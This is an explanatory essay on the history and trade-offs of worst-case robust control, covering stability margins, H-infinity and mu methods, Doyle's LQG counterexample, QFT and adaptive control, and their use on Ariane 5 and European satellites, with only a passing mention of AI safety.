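# Why engineers adopted or shelved worst-case robust methods, and what that suggests for AI safety

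## What worst-case design is and what it costs

Worst-case design means building a system to meet its requirement under every condition in a stated set, not only the conditions its designers expect. Much of its mathematics comes from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, autopilots and refinery temperature controls, where it is called robust control. The protection usually means worse ordinary performance, higher expense or more engineering time, and some industries have accepted these trade-offs while others have not. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now propose similar guarantees for AI systems, and the developers of those systems would face trade-offs too.

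### Feedback, models and margins

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which could be a room, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. To choose a controller, they need a model of the plant, a set of equations that predicts its response to each action, and the model is always somewhat wrong. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) illustrates this with data from the drive maker Seagate, plotting the measured responses of many hard disk drives over the single simple model used for design. The drives match the model for slow movements, but above a certain frequency their responses vary from drive to drive in strength and delay.

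Nominal design treats the best single model as exact. Worst-case design requires the controller to work for every member of an uncertainty set, which is the collection of models, disturbances or inputs that the guarantee is meant to cover. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) uses the usual form, a family of plants centred on the nominal model. For the disk drives, the set could be a band wide enough to contain every measured curve. The set assigns no probabilities to its members. *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a promise that a drone will not crash as long as gusts stay below 35 mph, which an engineer can make without knowing how often gusts of any given speed occur.

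Errors in the model matter because feedback can turn them into oscillation. If a shower is at the end of a long pipe and the water is cold, you turn the tap, feel no change, turn it further, and then get scalded. Gain is how strongly the loop reacts, and phase is how late the reaction comes, in degrees of a full cycle. A stability margin is how far either can drift before the loop becomes unstable. Flight control engineers typically ask for a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means the gain could double or halve, and a phase margin of 45 degrees (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*).

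These margins test one kind of error at a time, so they can make a design look more robust than it is. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet describe a loop that tolerates a 45-degree phase error, or a gain from 0.2 to 2.1 times nominal, but becomes unstable under a small change in both together. Engineers who designed controllers by hand seldom had this problem, because their controllers were too simple to produce it. A computer that searches a large family of controllers can produce it, and may improve both margins while doing so. Optimising for average performance does not guarantee robustness either. LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) control minimises an average cost under random noise, but its margins can be arbitrarily small, as John Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978. Seiler (2019) still uses that counterexample as a warning in *Robust Control*.

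The main worst-case alternative to that average is the H-infinity norm, the largest amplification from disturbances to errors over all frequencies:

‖G‖∞ = max over all frequencies ω of |G(jω)|

Here |G(jω)| is the factor by which the finished loop multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. If the plant has several inputs and outputs, the largest singular value of G, which is the most G can amplify a disturbance in any direction, replaces |G|. H-infinity control looks for the controller that minimises the largest value of this factor across all frequencies. Tedrake reports the standard criticisms that a method that minimises an average guarantees nothing about any particular case, while one that minimises the worst case may be needlessly cautious in every other case.

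### What it costs to cover a longer delay

A small example lets us quantify that caution. The plant is an integrator, meaning that it accumulates whatever the controller feeds it, as a tank accumulates water. The controller feeds it in proportion to the error, with a gain of k per second. If measurements arrive instantly, the error decays as e^(−kt), so a larger k always makes it decay faster and never causes instability.

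Now let each measurement arrive τ seconds late. The loop reacts with strength k/ω at frequency ω, so the strength is exactly one at ω = k. At that frequency the integrator itself lags by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds a further lag of kτ. Once the total reaches half a cycle, each correction reinforces the error it was meant to remove. What is left before that point is the phase margin:

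phase margin = π/2 − kτ

Frazzoli (2010), in *Time delays*, derives that a delay reduces the phase margin of any such loop in proportion to the loop's speed. One remedy is to lower the gain.

If the designer requires a margin of 60 degrees, or π/3, then kτ can be at most π/6, about 0.524. This limits k to 5.24 per second at a delay of 0.1 seconds and 2.62 at 0.2 seconds. If the delay is nearly always 0.1 seconds and reaches 0.2 only when a network is congested, a controller designed to cover both cases always responds at half the speed that the usual delay would allow.

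The slower controller gives up half the speed for an extra 30 degrees of margin on days when the delay doubles. The fast controller remains stable on those days, though its margin drops from 60 degrees to 30, and it becomes unstable only when the delay reaches 0.3 seconds. Choosing the slower controller is therefore sensible only if other things tend to go wrong on the same days.

A better controller would recover some of the speed, but the delay would still limit it. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* (single-input, single-output) consider an ideal controller limited only by the plant's delay, τ, and find that it can suppress disturbances only up to a frequency of roughly 1/τ. Doubling the delay therefore halves this limit for any controller, from about 10 radians per second with the short delay to about 5 with the long one.

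Worst-case design can sacrifice more than speed. According to the same notes, controllers from one worst-case method tend to be complicated even when the plant is simple. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht writes of "computational and conceptual costs" and observes that universities seldom teach the subject. Tedrake repeats a joke that robust control is encrypted and requires a secret code. A firm that wants worst-case guarantees has to find engineers who know how to produce them.

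### Which errors to allow

The delay example has one uncertain number, but real plants have many, so the designer must decide how large the errors can be and which combinations of them can occur.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet analyze a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs. When only one input is varied, the control loop stays stable at any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90 degrees. But the loop is unstable when one input's gain is 0.9 and the other's is 1.1 at the same time. When both gains can vary independently, the safe range is only 0.905 to 1.105.

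The structured singular value, usually written with the Greek letter mu, exists to catch this. It measures how much uncertainty of a known structure a loop can tolerate:

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

M is a matrix that describes how the loop responds to the errors, Δ is a matrix of errors, and the determinant reaches zero at the point where the loop becomes unstable. The designer chooses which patterns of error are allowed, so μ depends on that choice as much as on the machine. A large μ means that a small error of an allowed kind is enough to make the loop unstable.

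A two-channel example shows how much can hang on it. In *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback, considers a loop in steady state with this matrix:

T = rows (0.5, 250) and (0, 0.5)

The 250 means that a signal in one channel, B, comes out 250 times as large in the other, A. If each channel can err only on its own, with relative errors a in A and b in B, the determinant is (1 − 0.5a)(1 − 0.5b). The 250 does not appear in it, and the loop does not fail until one of the errors reaches 2, or 200 per cent, so it looks very safe. If errors can also couple the channels, so that a little of A's signal leaks into B, a leak of 0.004 is enough to make the loop fail, because the 250 multiplies it to exactly 1 and the determinant becomes zero.

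So the same machine with the same controller has a tolerance of 2 if the channels err separately, but only 0.004 if their errors can couple. Suppose a customer demands that the loop survive errors of size 0.1. An engineer who believes the channels err separately can keep the existing design, which tolerates errors twenty times that large. An engineer who believes that errors can couple must reduce T's largest stretch from 250 to below 10, which requires different feedback, probably slower, or different hardware. They can't determine which of them is right from T alone, and need to know something about the wiring.

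### Three complaints in one word

Recht writes in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that "people hate robust control because it gives them conservative policies." Conservatism here means protection beyond what the real system needs. Engineers use the word for at least three different complaints, and resolving one does not resolve the others.

Sometimes the complaint is that the set contains cases that cannot happen. If no physical path leads from channel A to channel B, a design that guards against a leak between them gives up performance for no benefit. Engineers can fix this by learning more about the plant, for example by measuring more drives and tracing the wiring, and then shrinking the set. They have reason to shrink it carefully, though. Trefethen (2007), in *Why structured eigenvalue perturbation analysis may be inappropriate for analyzing robustness*, doubts that realistic errors are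 always the right ones to study. His best guess is that the tolerance to arbitrary errors is useful because it indicates how strongly the system reacts to ordinary disturbances. The matrix T is an example. Even if the leak is impossible, a disturbance of size 1 in channel B still arrives in channel A as 250, and an engineer who had looked only at the figure of 2 would have missed it.

Another complaint is that the guarantee can be too pessimistic even when the set is exactly right. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general (Lall 2001, *Summary and conclusions*), which means that no known method is fast in every case, so engineers compute bounds instead. For T with separate errors, the crudest bound on μ is the matrix's largest stretch, 250, which certifies safety only up to 0.004. If channel B is measured in a unit that makes its numbers a million times larger, the 250 shrinks to 0.00025,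 the largest stretch falls to just over 0.5, and the certified tolerance rises to almost 2. The change of units leaves the machine and the set as they were, so the conservatism came entirely from the first calculation.

With only a few independent errors, the best such rescaling gives the exact answer, but with more it may leave a gap. The software that NASA demonstrates in its course slides reports lower and upper bounds on μ, so the user knows the range in which the true margin lies. If that range is narrow, approximation in the mathematics does not explain the cost of worst-case design.

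Cruder shortcuts can give much looser bounds. Grauer's paper includes a model of the X-29, an experimental jet, flying at nine tenths of the speed of sound. The loop in that model amplifies disturbances by at most a factor of 2.7. The standard formula converts that peak into a guaranteed phase margin of about 21 degrees, while the model's actual margin is 35 degrees.

The hardest objection to answer is that the worst case is real and the calculation is exact, but the event almost never happens. Say the 0.2-second delay occurs for one hour a year. The slow controller then runs at half the speed it could for the other 8,700 hours or so. Better modelling will not help, because the delay does occur and belongs in the set, and a tighter bound will not help, because the calculation is already exact. The engineer has to judge how bad that one hour could be. Few people would accept the slower controller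 to stop a tank from overflowing into a drain, but they might accept it for an aircraft.

People who make this last complaint do not always notice that calling an event rare is a claim about its probability. Tedrake defends worst-case methods on the grounds that such probabilities are often very difficult to establish. The designer may have specified a set of possibilities without probabilities because nobody had a trustworthy distribution. Sometimes the controller can measure the delay as it happens and slow down only when it needs to. The guarantee then depends on the measurement never failing at the wrong moment, which is another worst-case claim, though perhaps an easier one to check.

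### The part that no design removes

Suppose the set is right, the bound is tight and everyone agrees that the worst case matters. Some cost will remain, and the reason is a theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945. It concerns the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Below one, feedback is helping. Above one, it is making matters worse. The theorem fixes the total:

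∫ ln|S(jω)| dω, over all frequencies from zero to infinity, = π × (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates)

For a plant that is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression of disturbances at some frequencies is balanced by amplification at others. For an unstable plant, the right-hand side is positive, so amplification outweighs suppression. *Bode Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives the conditions for this result, chiefly that the loop's response must fall off faster than one over frequency. A bare integrator with no delay does not meet that condition and avoids the trade-off, but adding any delay makes the right-hand side zero again. In the example above, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and k = 5.24, the loop suppresses disturbances slower than about 0.8 cycles per second and amplifies those somewhat faster, by up to 63 per cent at around 1.8 cycles per second.

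In a lecture first given in 1989, Stein (2003) proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt", which the control designer, like a ditch digger, can move around but never get rid of. The highest point of the heap, the peak of |S|, is the inverse of the loop's distance from instability. A designer who wants to stay well away from instability must therefore keep the heap low, and so cannot dig deep anywhere else. This trade-off between ordinary performance and safety applies to every controller, whatever method produced it.

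In theory, a control loop could spread the amplification of disturbances very thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies. Stein replied that this would require the loop to behave precisely at frequencies where no physical hardware does. Motors lag, structures bend and computers sample at finite rates, so the loop has to do all its reducing and amplifying below a limit he called the available bandwidth. He applied the idea to the X-29. Without control, any deviation of the aircraft's nose would double in about 0.12 seconds. He calculated that with hardware good to 40 radians per second, disturbances at some frequencies would grow by a factor of at least 1.75. His sketch of the best achievable loop had a phase margin of 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45, and several teams had spent a long time looking for a controller that would do better than his sketch.

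Grauer's re-examination confirms the conservation law but shows that the available bandwidth depends on the control design as well as the hardware. He followed one model of the X-29 through three stages of its control loop: the basic loop, the loop with its sensor and filters added, and the loop with a further element that compensates for delay. The integral was 9.5872 at every stage, while the available bandwidth was about 25 radians per second at the first stage, 16 at the second and 40 at the third. Grauer judges Stein's calculation useful for insight but too imprecise to design with.

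## The dispute over conservatism in control theory since 1978

Robust control began as a reaction against LQG, the average-cost method that dominated academic control theory by the early 1970s. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, the first attempts to use LQG on realistic problems, in 1975, disappointed its supporters. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Another study, of the F-8C Crusader jet, recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs derived from pure theory. Safonov and Fan blame neglect of stability margins, which were part of an older theory that most doctoral students in control no longer studied.

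Supporters of LQG could defend it by citing stability guarantees for part of the controller. An LQG controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's states (numbers such as position and speed that describe its condition) from noisy measurements, with a regulator, which acts on those estimates. In 1975 P. K. Wong at MIT proved that if the regulator knew every state perfectly, the loop would stay stable even if the gain in every input channel fell by up to half or rose without limit. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans showed that it would also tolerate phase shifts of up to 60 degrees. Nobody had yet shown whether any such guarantee held once the filter was in the loop.

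### The 1978 counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a two-page note whose entire abstract is "There are none." His plant has two states, one control input u and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means that the designer cares more about errors than about control effort. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the measurement error, where

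f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Doyle then supposed that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if m satisfies both of these conditions:

m < 1 + 1/(df) and m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df)

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and an actuator 1 per cent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q or σ shrink the margin towards zero. Smaller values hardly help, because f and d can never fall below 4, so no choice of q and σ lets this loop tolerate a 6.25 per cent increase in gain. Flight control engineers typically ask that a loop tolerate a doubling. Assuming more noise, or penalising control effort less, made this loop more fragile, although designers of the time believed that either change would make a loop less sensitive to errors.

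This was one plant, with a disturbance that strikes both states at once, and Doyle concluded only that LQG designers would have to test the margins of each design, as classical designers always had. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which works on his own plant. If the filter is designed as if w entered only the second equation, where the control enters, with σ set to a million and q to 1, the loop tolerates any gain from about 0.52 to 6.05 times nominal. The larger margin comes with worse ordinary performance, because the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise and reacts more strongly to sensor noise. Engineers came to call this technique loop transfer recovery.

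LQG therefore remained in use after Doyle's counterexample. Much of today's model predictive control pairs a quadratic cost with a state estimator, as LQG does, and many of its stability proofs assume perfect knowledge of the states, the assumption that Doyle had removed.

Doyle later thought that both sides had been arguing about the wrong thing. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote that the regulator's guarantees had no practical value and that "the whole notion of guaranteed margins is a bit silly". He left the explanation for another paper, but a likely reason is that a margin that a method guarantees for every plant has to rest on idealisations such as perfect sensors. On a real plant, someone has to examine the hardware and work out what can go wrong.

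### Designing for the worst signal

The counterexample showed what LQG lacked but did not supply an alternative. Zames (1981) proposed one in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*. He objected to the problem that LQG solves, which requires a single known disturbance spectrum or a random process with known statistics. In many practical problems, the engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. Zames gave the example of audio equipment, where the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz rather than a single wide-band signal across the whole range. A design that does well on average across the range may still do badly at one tone.

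Zames also argued that average measures are poorly suited to handling errors in the plant model. Worst-case amplifications can be multiplied: if one component amplifies signals by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair amplifies them by at most 6. The quadratic average does not follow this rule, so it is hard to use for bounding the effect of an uncertain component. Zames therefore measured sensitivity by the largest amplification, weighted by frequency, and described the uncertain plant as a ball of possible plants around a nominal one, an approach that became H-infinity control.

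The mathematics took most of a decade to work out. A general solution from 1984 required a series of Riccati equations, the matrix equations familiar from LQG, and tended to produce controllers far more complicated than the plant. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) reduced the work to two Riccati equations. The engineer chooses a target γ for the worst amplification and solves both equations. If the solutions exist, are positive definite, and have a product whose spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue in size) is below γ², some controller meets the target, and the paper gives a formula for all such controllers. Otherwise, no controller meets it. The engineer then lowers or raises γ and repeats the test.

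Doyle and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player picks the disturbance to make the error as large as possible and the other picks the control to keep it small. They also point out that the main controller in their family approaches the LQG controller as γ goes to infinity. An engineer who finds the minimum γ too cautious can choose a larger value, for a design that is in effect between worst-case and average-case.

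Two drawbacks remained. The controller has as many states as the plant and the engineer's weighting functions combined, which can be a lot for a small flight computer. A later method, structured H-infinity, lets the engineer choose a simpler form in advance. The design is also based on a disturbance that concentrates its energy at the loop's most vulnerable frequency, while most real noise spreads over many frequencies.

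Doyle conceded the second point in his 1996 review. Treating noise as an adversary would seem misguided, he wrote, except that it allowed engineers to handle noise and plant errors with the same mathematics. In his words, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." So at least some of the conservatism that practitioners complained about came from mathematical convenience rather than from a belief that noise was hostile.

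By then Fernando Paganini, at Caltech, had found a way to remove some of the conservatism. He described white noise as the set of signals that pass certain statistical tests for whiteness, which let engineers analyse the average effect of noise and the worst case over plants in one calculation. Doyle thought this result "essentially closed" the original argument about LQG's robustness, though he acknowledged open questions about computing controllers as well as checking them.

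### A more realistic set, and the difficulty of computing with it

Critics also objected that the ball of plants contains every error of the permitted size, including physically impossible leaks between channels, like the one that had such a large effect in Recht's two-channel loop. The small-gain test, the basic stability test of robust control, multiplies the largest permitted error by the loop's largest response to it and requires a result below one. The test is exact for the full ball, so if it fails, some error of the permitted size makes the loop unstable, but that error may be physically impossible.

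Researchers responded by giving the set of plants some structure, in steps that Safonov and Fan trace. In 1980 Safonov defined a stability margin for errors confined to separate channels, and in 1982 Doyle named its reciprocal the structured singular value, or μ. In the same year Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein showed that a performance requirement can be included in the calculation as an additional fictitious error. Engineers could then check at once whether every plant in the set would be stable and meet the performance requirement.

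μ turned out to be hard to compute. Rescaling the channels gives its exact value when there are at most three independent complex errors, meaning components whose strength and lag are both unknown. For real errors, such as an uncertain mass or stiffness, Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that computing μ is NP-hard, and that it remains so when real and complex errors occur together, as they do in most practical models. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the point in a box that maximises a quadratic expression that may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They turn each variable's allowed range into an uncertain parameter and the expression into a performance requirement, so a fast exact method for μ would also solve all of those problems quickly. They concluded that looking for exact methods was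 futile except for small systems.

Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, proved a considerably worse result for the case where all the errors are real. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to overestimate μ by at most a given factor, whether that factor is ten, a thousand or one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof uses the case where μ is zero, which means that no error of the permitted kind causes instability, however large it is. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so a method with such a guarantee would always detect this case, and Fu showed that detecting it is NP-hard. For complex errors, however, the rescaling bound can exceed the true μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the problem.

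These theorems describe the worst possible problem. Braatz and colleagues expected approximations to work on typical problems, and Fu also encouraged the search for methods that do well in practice. Engineers who designed controllers for the worst case thus relied on software whose speed and accuracy they could defend only for typical cases. I think this inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, because an upper bound on μ that is too high reduces performance but never safety.

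### Horowitz against the optimisers

Isaac Horowitz had been designing feedback for uncertain plants since 1959, and Zames credited him with stressing the need to do so. His method, quantitative feedback theory (QFT), uses bounds at several frequencies instead of a single worst-case number. At each frequency, the engineer plots how the plant's gain and phase lag vary over the uncertainty set and works out what the loop must do for every plant in the set to meet the specification. The engineer then shapes the loop by hand to satisfy all the bounds.

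Doyle (1986), in *Quantitative Feedback Theory (QFT) and Robust Control*, found QFT's philosophy attractive but the claims for it unjustified. Advocates presented QFT as a complete treatment of highly uncertain systems with many inputs and outputs. Doyle gave counterexamples to the main theorem behind that claim, even though the theorem already excluded many plants, including those with right-half-plane zeros, whose output often moves the wrong way at first. Horowitz and his former student Oded Yaniv published replies in 1987.

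Horowitz was still making his case in 1992, in an address that Houpis and Chandler (1992) published in *Quantitative Feedback Theory Symposium Proceedings*. He thought that the main drawback of feedback was the bandwidth it requires, and that designers who optimised the sensitivity S could not see this drawback. S equals 1/(1 + L), where L is the response around the loop. At high frequencies L is small. If its size rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the size of S changes by at most about 1 per cent, from 0.999 to 0.99, but ten times as much sensor noise reaches the actuators.

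The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair criticism of any design that penalises S alone. But an answer was available by 1981, when Safonov and others set out the role of a second quantity, L/(1 + L), which rises about tenfold in Horowitz's example. A designer who limits both will notice the extra noise. Horowitz's remaining complaint was about transparency. He argued that QFT let an ordinary engineer see the trade-offs of a tighter specification at each frequency, and that optimising one global number hid them.

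Later teaching has taken roughly a middle position. In their Lund University course *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström recommend QFT when model uncertainty is the main problem and say that it gives designers good intuition. They consider it strongest for systems with a single input and output, whereas Doyle's counterexamples had concerned systems with more than one input or output.

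Customers were paying little attention to any of this. At the dinner of the same 1992 symposium, Eduard Eitelberg, a QFT enthusiast from Durban, reported that he had asked 23 researchers and their contacts about industrial uses. Ten replied, and none of them knew of an application in process control. He also cited a typical cost breakdown for a control project from the chemical company ICI. Instruments and computer systems took 55 per cent, while "benefits analysis", the only item that dealt with feedback design, took 1 per cent. Eitelberg advised using QFT in such projects without mentioning it.

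### Learning the plant instead of covering the set

Adaptive control seemed to offer a way to avoid conservatism. Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains while they run, so in principle they can identify which plant in the set is the actual one and no longer have to allow for the others. By 1980, proofs had established that the standard schemes were stable if the designer knew the order of the plant (the number of states in its model).

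Charles Rohrs, then at MIT, and his colleagues challenged that proviso. Safonov and Fan summarise the finding as "vanishingly small robustness", the same charge Doyle had made against LQG. In the best-known example, the designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), where s is the frequency variable. The real plant also contains a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which makes almost no difference to slow movements. The modelled plant is stable under any amount of proportional feedback, but the real one becomes unstable once the feedback gain passes about 17. The adaptive schemes kept adjusting their gains as long as any error remained, and a small persistent disturbance leaves an error that no gain can remove, so in the simulations the gain drifted upwards until the loop became unstable.

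Defenders replied that the examples used poor designs. Karl Åström argued in 1983 that the input signals contained too little information at the important frequencies for the controller to adjust itself properly. Others changed the adjustment rules. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović added a leak that continually pulls the gains back towards safe values, and other researchers switched off adaptation when the error was small. These repairs work, but they reduce accuracy, since a controller with a leak generally no longer drives the error to zero. They also typically require some bound on the disturbance or the unmodelled dynamics, so a designer who had hoped to avoid specifying an uncertainty set still has to specify one.

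Horowitz had little sympathy for either side. In his 1992 address he said he knew of no adaptive method whose advantage over an ordinary fixed controller had been quantified, except in some work by his own school.

### Robust to the plant, fragile in the controller

In 1997 Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya turned the charge of fragility on robust control itself. Their paper, "Robust, fragile, or optimal?", took controllers that other authors had designed by H-infinity, μ and related methods, and perturbed the controllers instead of the plants. Some of them failed after absurdly small changes. One was a sixth-order controller for the plant

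P(s) = (s − 1)/((s + 1)(s − 2))

that its designers had built to withstand a 3.5-fold increase in gain. A change of less than one part in a million in its coefficients, if it went in the worst direction, made the loop unstable. The uncertainty set had covered the plant and left out the controller, whose coefficients an engineer has to round off and store in a real computer.

Pertti Mäkilä replied in 1998 that the problem lay largely in the form in which people write such controllers, and Keel and Bhattacharyya answered him in the same journal. The polynomial (s + 1)⁶ illustrates Mäkilä's point, because it is fragile when multiplied out but not when stored as six separate factors, though both forms describe the same controller. The constant term of the multiplied-out form is 1, and changing it by one part in a million moves all six roots by 0.1. The same relative change to the constant in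 one of the separate factors moves one root by a millionth.

The choice of plant also matters. This one is unstable, with a growth rate of 2, and has a right-half-plane zero at 1. For every controller that stabilises it, the sensitivity must peak at 3 or more, and the highest gain the loop tolerates must be less than four times the lowest. A designer who uses nearly all of that range for gain increases has almost none left for decreases. I read this as a case of Stein's "dirt" more than as a defect of H-infinity control. The designers asked for one kind of robustness and the optimiser produced it, but the loop lost robustness where they had set no requirement. That still supports Keel and Bhattacharyya's practical advice to check the design.

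### Two compromises with probability

None of these replies ended the complaints about conservatism, which Recht was still reporting in 2026. Two methods from mathematical optimisation address this conservatism more directly by allowing the guarantee to fail occasionally. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) dates robust optimisation to the 1990s, about a decade after robust control, although Allen Soyster published an early version in 1973.

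Soyster's method assumes that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. Imagine a ship that carries 200 containers, each of which may weigh up to a tonne more or less than its label states. Soyster's plan leaves 200 tonnes of capacity unused. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed in 2004 that the planner instead set a budget, Γ, for how many of the n uncertain numbers can be at their worst together. The plan is then certain to hold if no more than Γ of them deviate. If more do, but the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, it still holds with high probability:

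chance of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

With n = 200, a budget of about 43 lowers the bound to 1 per cent, so the ship needs to keep about 43 tonnes free instead of 200.

Even this bound is cautious. If each container were equally likely to be a full tonne too heavy or too light, the total load would be more than 43 tonnes too heavy only about once in a thousand voyages. The assumption that the errors are independent is a more serious weakness. If all 200 containers crossed the same faulty weighbridge, their errors could all go the same way, and the reserve would fall short by up to 157 tonnes. The reserve therefore doesn't protect against common causes, which are often why several things go wrong at once.

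The scenario approach of Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi, from the mid-2000s, dispenses with the set and samples from it. The engineer draws N cases at random and finds the best design that works for all of them. For convex problems, in which any local optimum is also the global one, it is enough to take

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust, ε is the acceptable probability that the design fails in a new case, and β is the probability that the sample was so unlucky that the promise about ε is false. With ε = 0.01, β = one in a million and d = 10, N is about 4,760. The number of uncertain parameters does not appear in the formula. A plant with hundreds of them, for which exact calculation of μ is hopeless, needs no more samples than a plant with two, provided that the design problem is convex.

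The engineer gives up any knowledge of the cases in the remaining 1 per cent. In the network whose delay doubles for one hour a year, a sample of 4,760 random moments has a 58 per cent chance of missing that hour. If it does, the resulting controller may take no account of the longer delay. Aviation could not accept such a risk. Parrilo's lecture gives the example of the United States, where a success rate of 99.9 per cent over 90,000 flights a day would mean 90 crashes daily.

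An engineer can choose a smaller ε, but the number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/ε. Limiting failures to one in a million requires about 48 million samples, each of which may be a full simulation. The samples must also come from the distribution of conditions that the plant will meet, including one-in-a-million events, and engineers often do not know that distribution. The formula offers no protection against an opponent who deliberately looks for conditions that the sample missed.

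## Rockets and satellites in Europe

European space companies are the clearest case of an industry that adopted H-infinity control and kept using it. Their engineers used it on Ariane 5, Europe's heavy launcher, and on large telecommunications satellites, and described the benefits and difficulties. VEGA, a smaller European launcher, is a useful comparison because it flew with a hand-tuned classical controller.

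### Why a rocket is hard to steer

A rocket climbing through the atmosphere is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. The air pushes at a point ahead of the centre of gravity, so once the nose tips to one side, the air tips it further. The controller corrects this by swivelling the engine nozzle. Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues (2016), in *Structured H-Infinity Control Based on Classical Control Parameters*, start from a model of VEGA that amounts to one equation:

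d²ψ/dt² = aψ + kβ

Here ψ is the rocket's tilt, β is the nozzle angle, a measures how hard the air pushes the nose over, and k measures how strongly the nozzle turns the rocket. Suppose the controller swivels the nozzle by P times the tilt, in the direction that corrects it, and adds a second term to damp the motion. The rocket stays upright only if kP is greater than a, so kP/a is the factor by which the gain P can fall before the rocket topples. VEGA's designers require this factor to be at least 2, or 6 decibels.

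Errors in the model reduce that margin. *Thrust Vector Control for Flexible Launch Vehicles* (Diz, Theodoulis and Simplício, 2026) allows for errors of 20 per cent in aerodynamic quantities and 10 per cent in most others. If the air pushes 20 per cent harder than predicted and the thrust is 10 per cent weaker, the factor of 2 falls to 2 × 0.9/1.2, or 1.5.

A higher gain would restore the margin, but a rocket is long and thin, so it bends. Its sensors register the bending as rotation, and a controller that reacts strongly to it can amplify the vibration. Liquid propellant also sloshes, and computers and actuators add delay, about 39 milliseconds on VEGA. The gain therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and both change as the rocket burns fuel and gathers speed. The air pushes hardest on VEGA about 55 seconds into the flight.

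In wind, the sideways load on a rocket's structure depends on the air pressure and the angle at which the rocket meets the air. Turning into the wind reduces this load but takes the rocket off its planned path. Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier (2017) write in *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* that "an ill-known system cannot be controlled in a highly efficient way."

Engineers also get few chances to learn from flights. VEGA flew eleven times between February 2012 and November 2017, and each new payload changes the rocket's mass and how it bends. Engineers therefore have to use models to work out nearly everything before launch.

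### Ariane 5

Ariane 5's first controller for rigid-body motion was an LQG design. According to Diz and colleagues, LQG handled several measurements at once better than classical methods did and took less time to design, but it guaranteed no stability margins.

ArianeGroup's predecessors developed an H-infinity controller and put it on the rocket after a test flight in 2001. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues report better performance and lower development cost but give no figures for either. They credit two features of the method. The controller's response weakens at high frequencies, which helps it avoid exciting the bending modes, and engineers could set the trade-off between their objectives separately at each frequency.

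They also name two drawbacks. One was that the controller grows with the detail of the model and the number of objectives. Each bending mode adds two states, and each frequency-dependent weighting function, which expresses an objective, adds at least one. The Ariane 5 team restricted its design choices so that it would not have to shrink the controller afterwards, which can spoil the properties the calculation secured.

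The other drawback was that the method became conservative when the engineers combined many objectives. Suppose they want to limit the effect of wind on load and the effect of sensor noise on nozzle movement. The standard calculation puts both effects in one matrix, along with the effects of wind on nozzle movement and of noise on load, and limits the amplification of the whole matrix. If all four entries equal 1, the matrix amplifies by 2, even though each effect the engineers wanted to limit is only 1. The optimiser may then give up performance to reduce effects that nobody had set a limit on.

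### Satellites that bend

Telecommunications satellites bend even more readily than rockets, though they don't have to contend with air. Christian Philippe of the European Space Agency (ESA) described the problem for the IEEE Control Systems Society in *H-infinity Control for European Telecommunication Satellites* (2014). Large solar arrays turn once a day relative to the satellite's body, which changes the frequencies at which the structure vibrates. Almost nothing damps the vibration. When thrusters fire to correct the orbit, the controller has to keep the pointing error below 0.1 degrees without making the arrays swing.

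Engineers had already solved this with classical methods, but Philippe complained that it took skilled people a long series of manual adjustments and that the result did not carry over easily to the next satellite. In the early 1990s, European companies began research on H-infinity control with outside laboratories. They wanted procedures that could adapt quickly to a changed model, and shorter development times to compete better in the world market. Philippe writes that H-infinity techniques met these needs.

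European engineers also applied the method to SILEX, a laser terminal that had to keep its beam on another satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away, and to the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship that docked itself with the International Space Station. Both jobs required precise control of a craft that vibrated or carried moving propellant.

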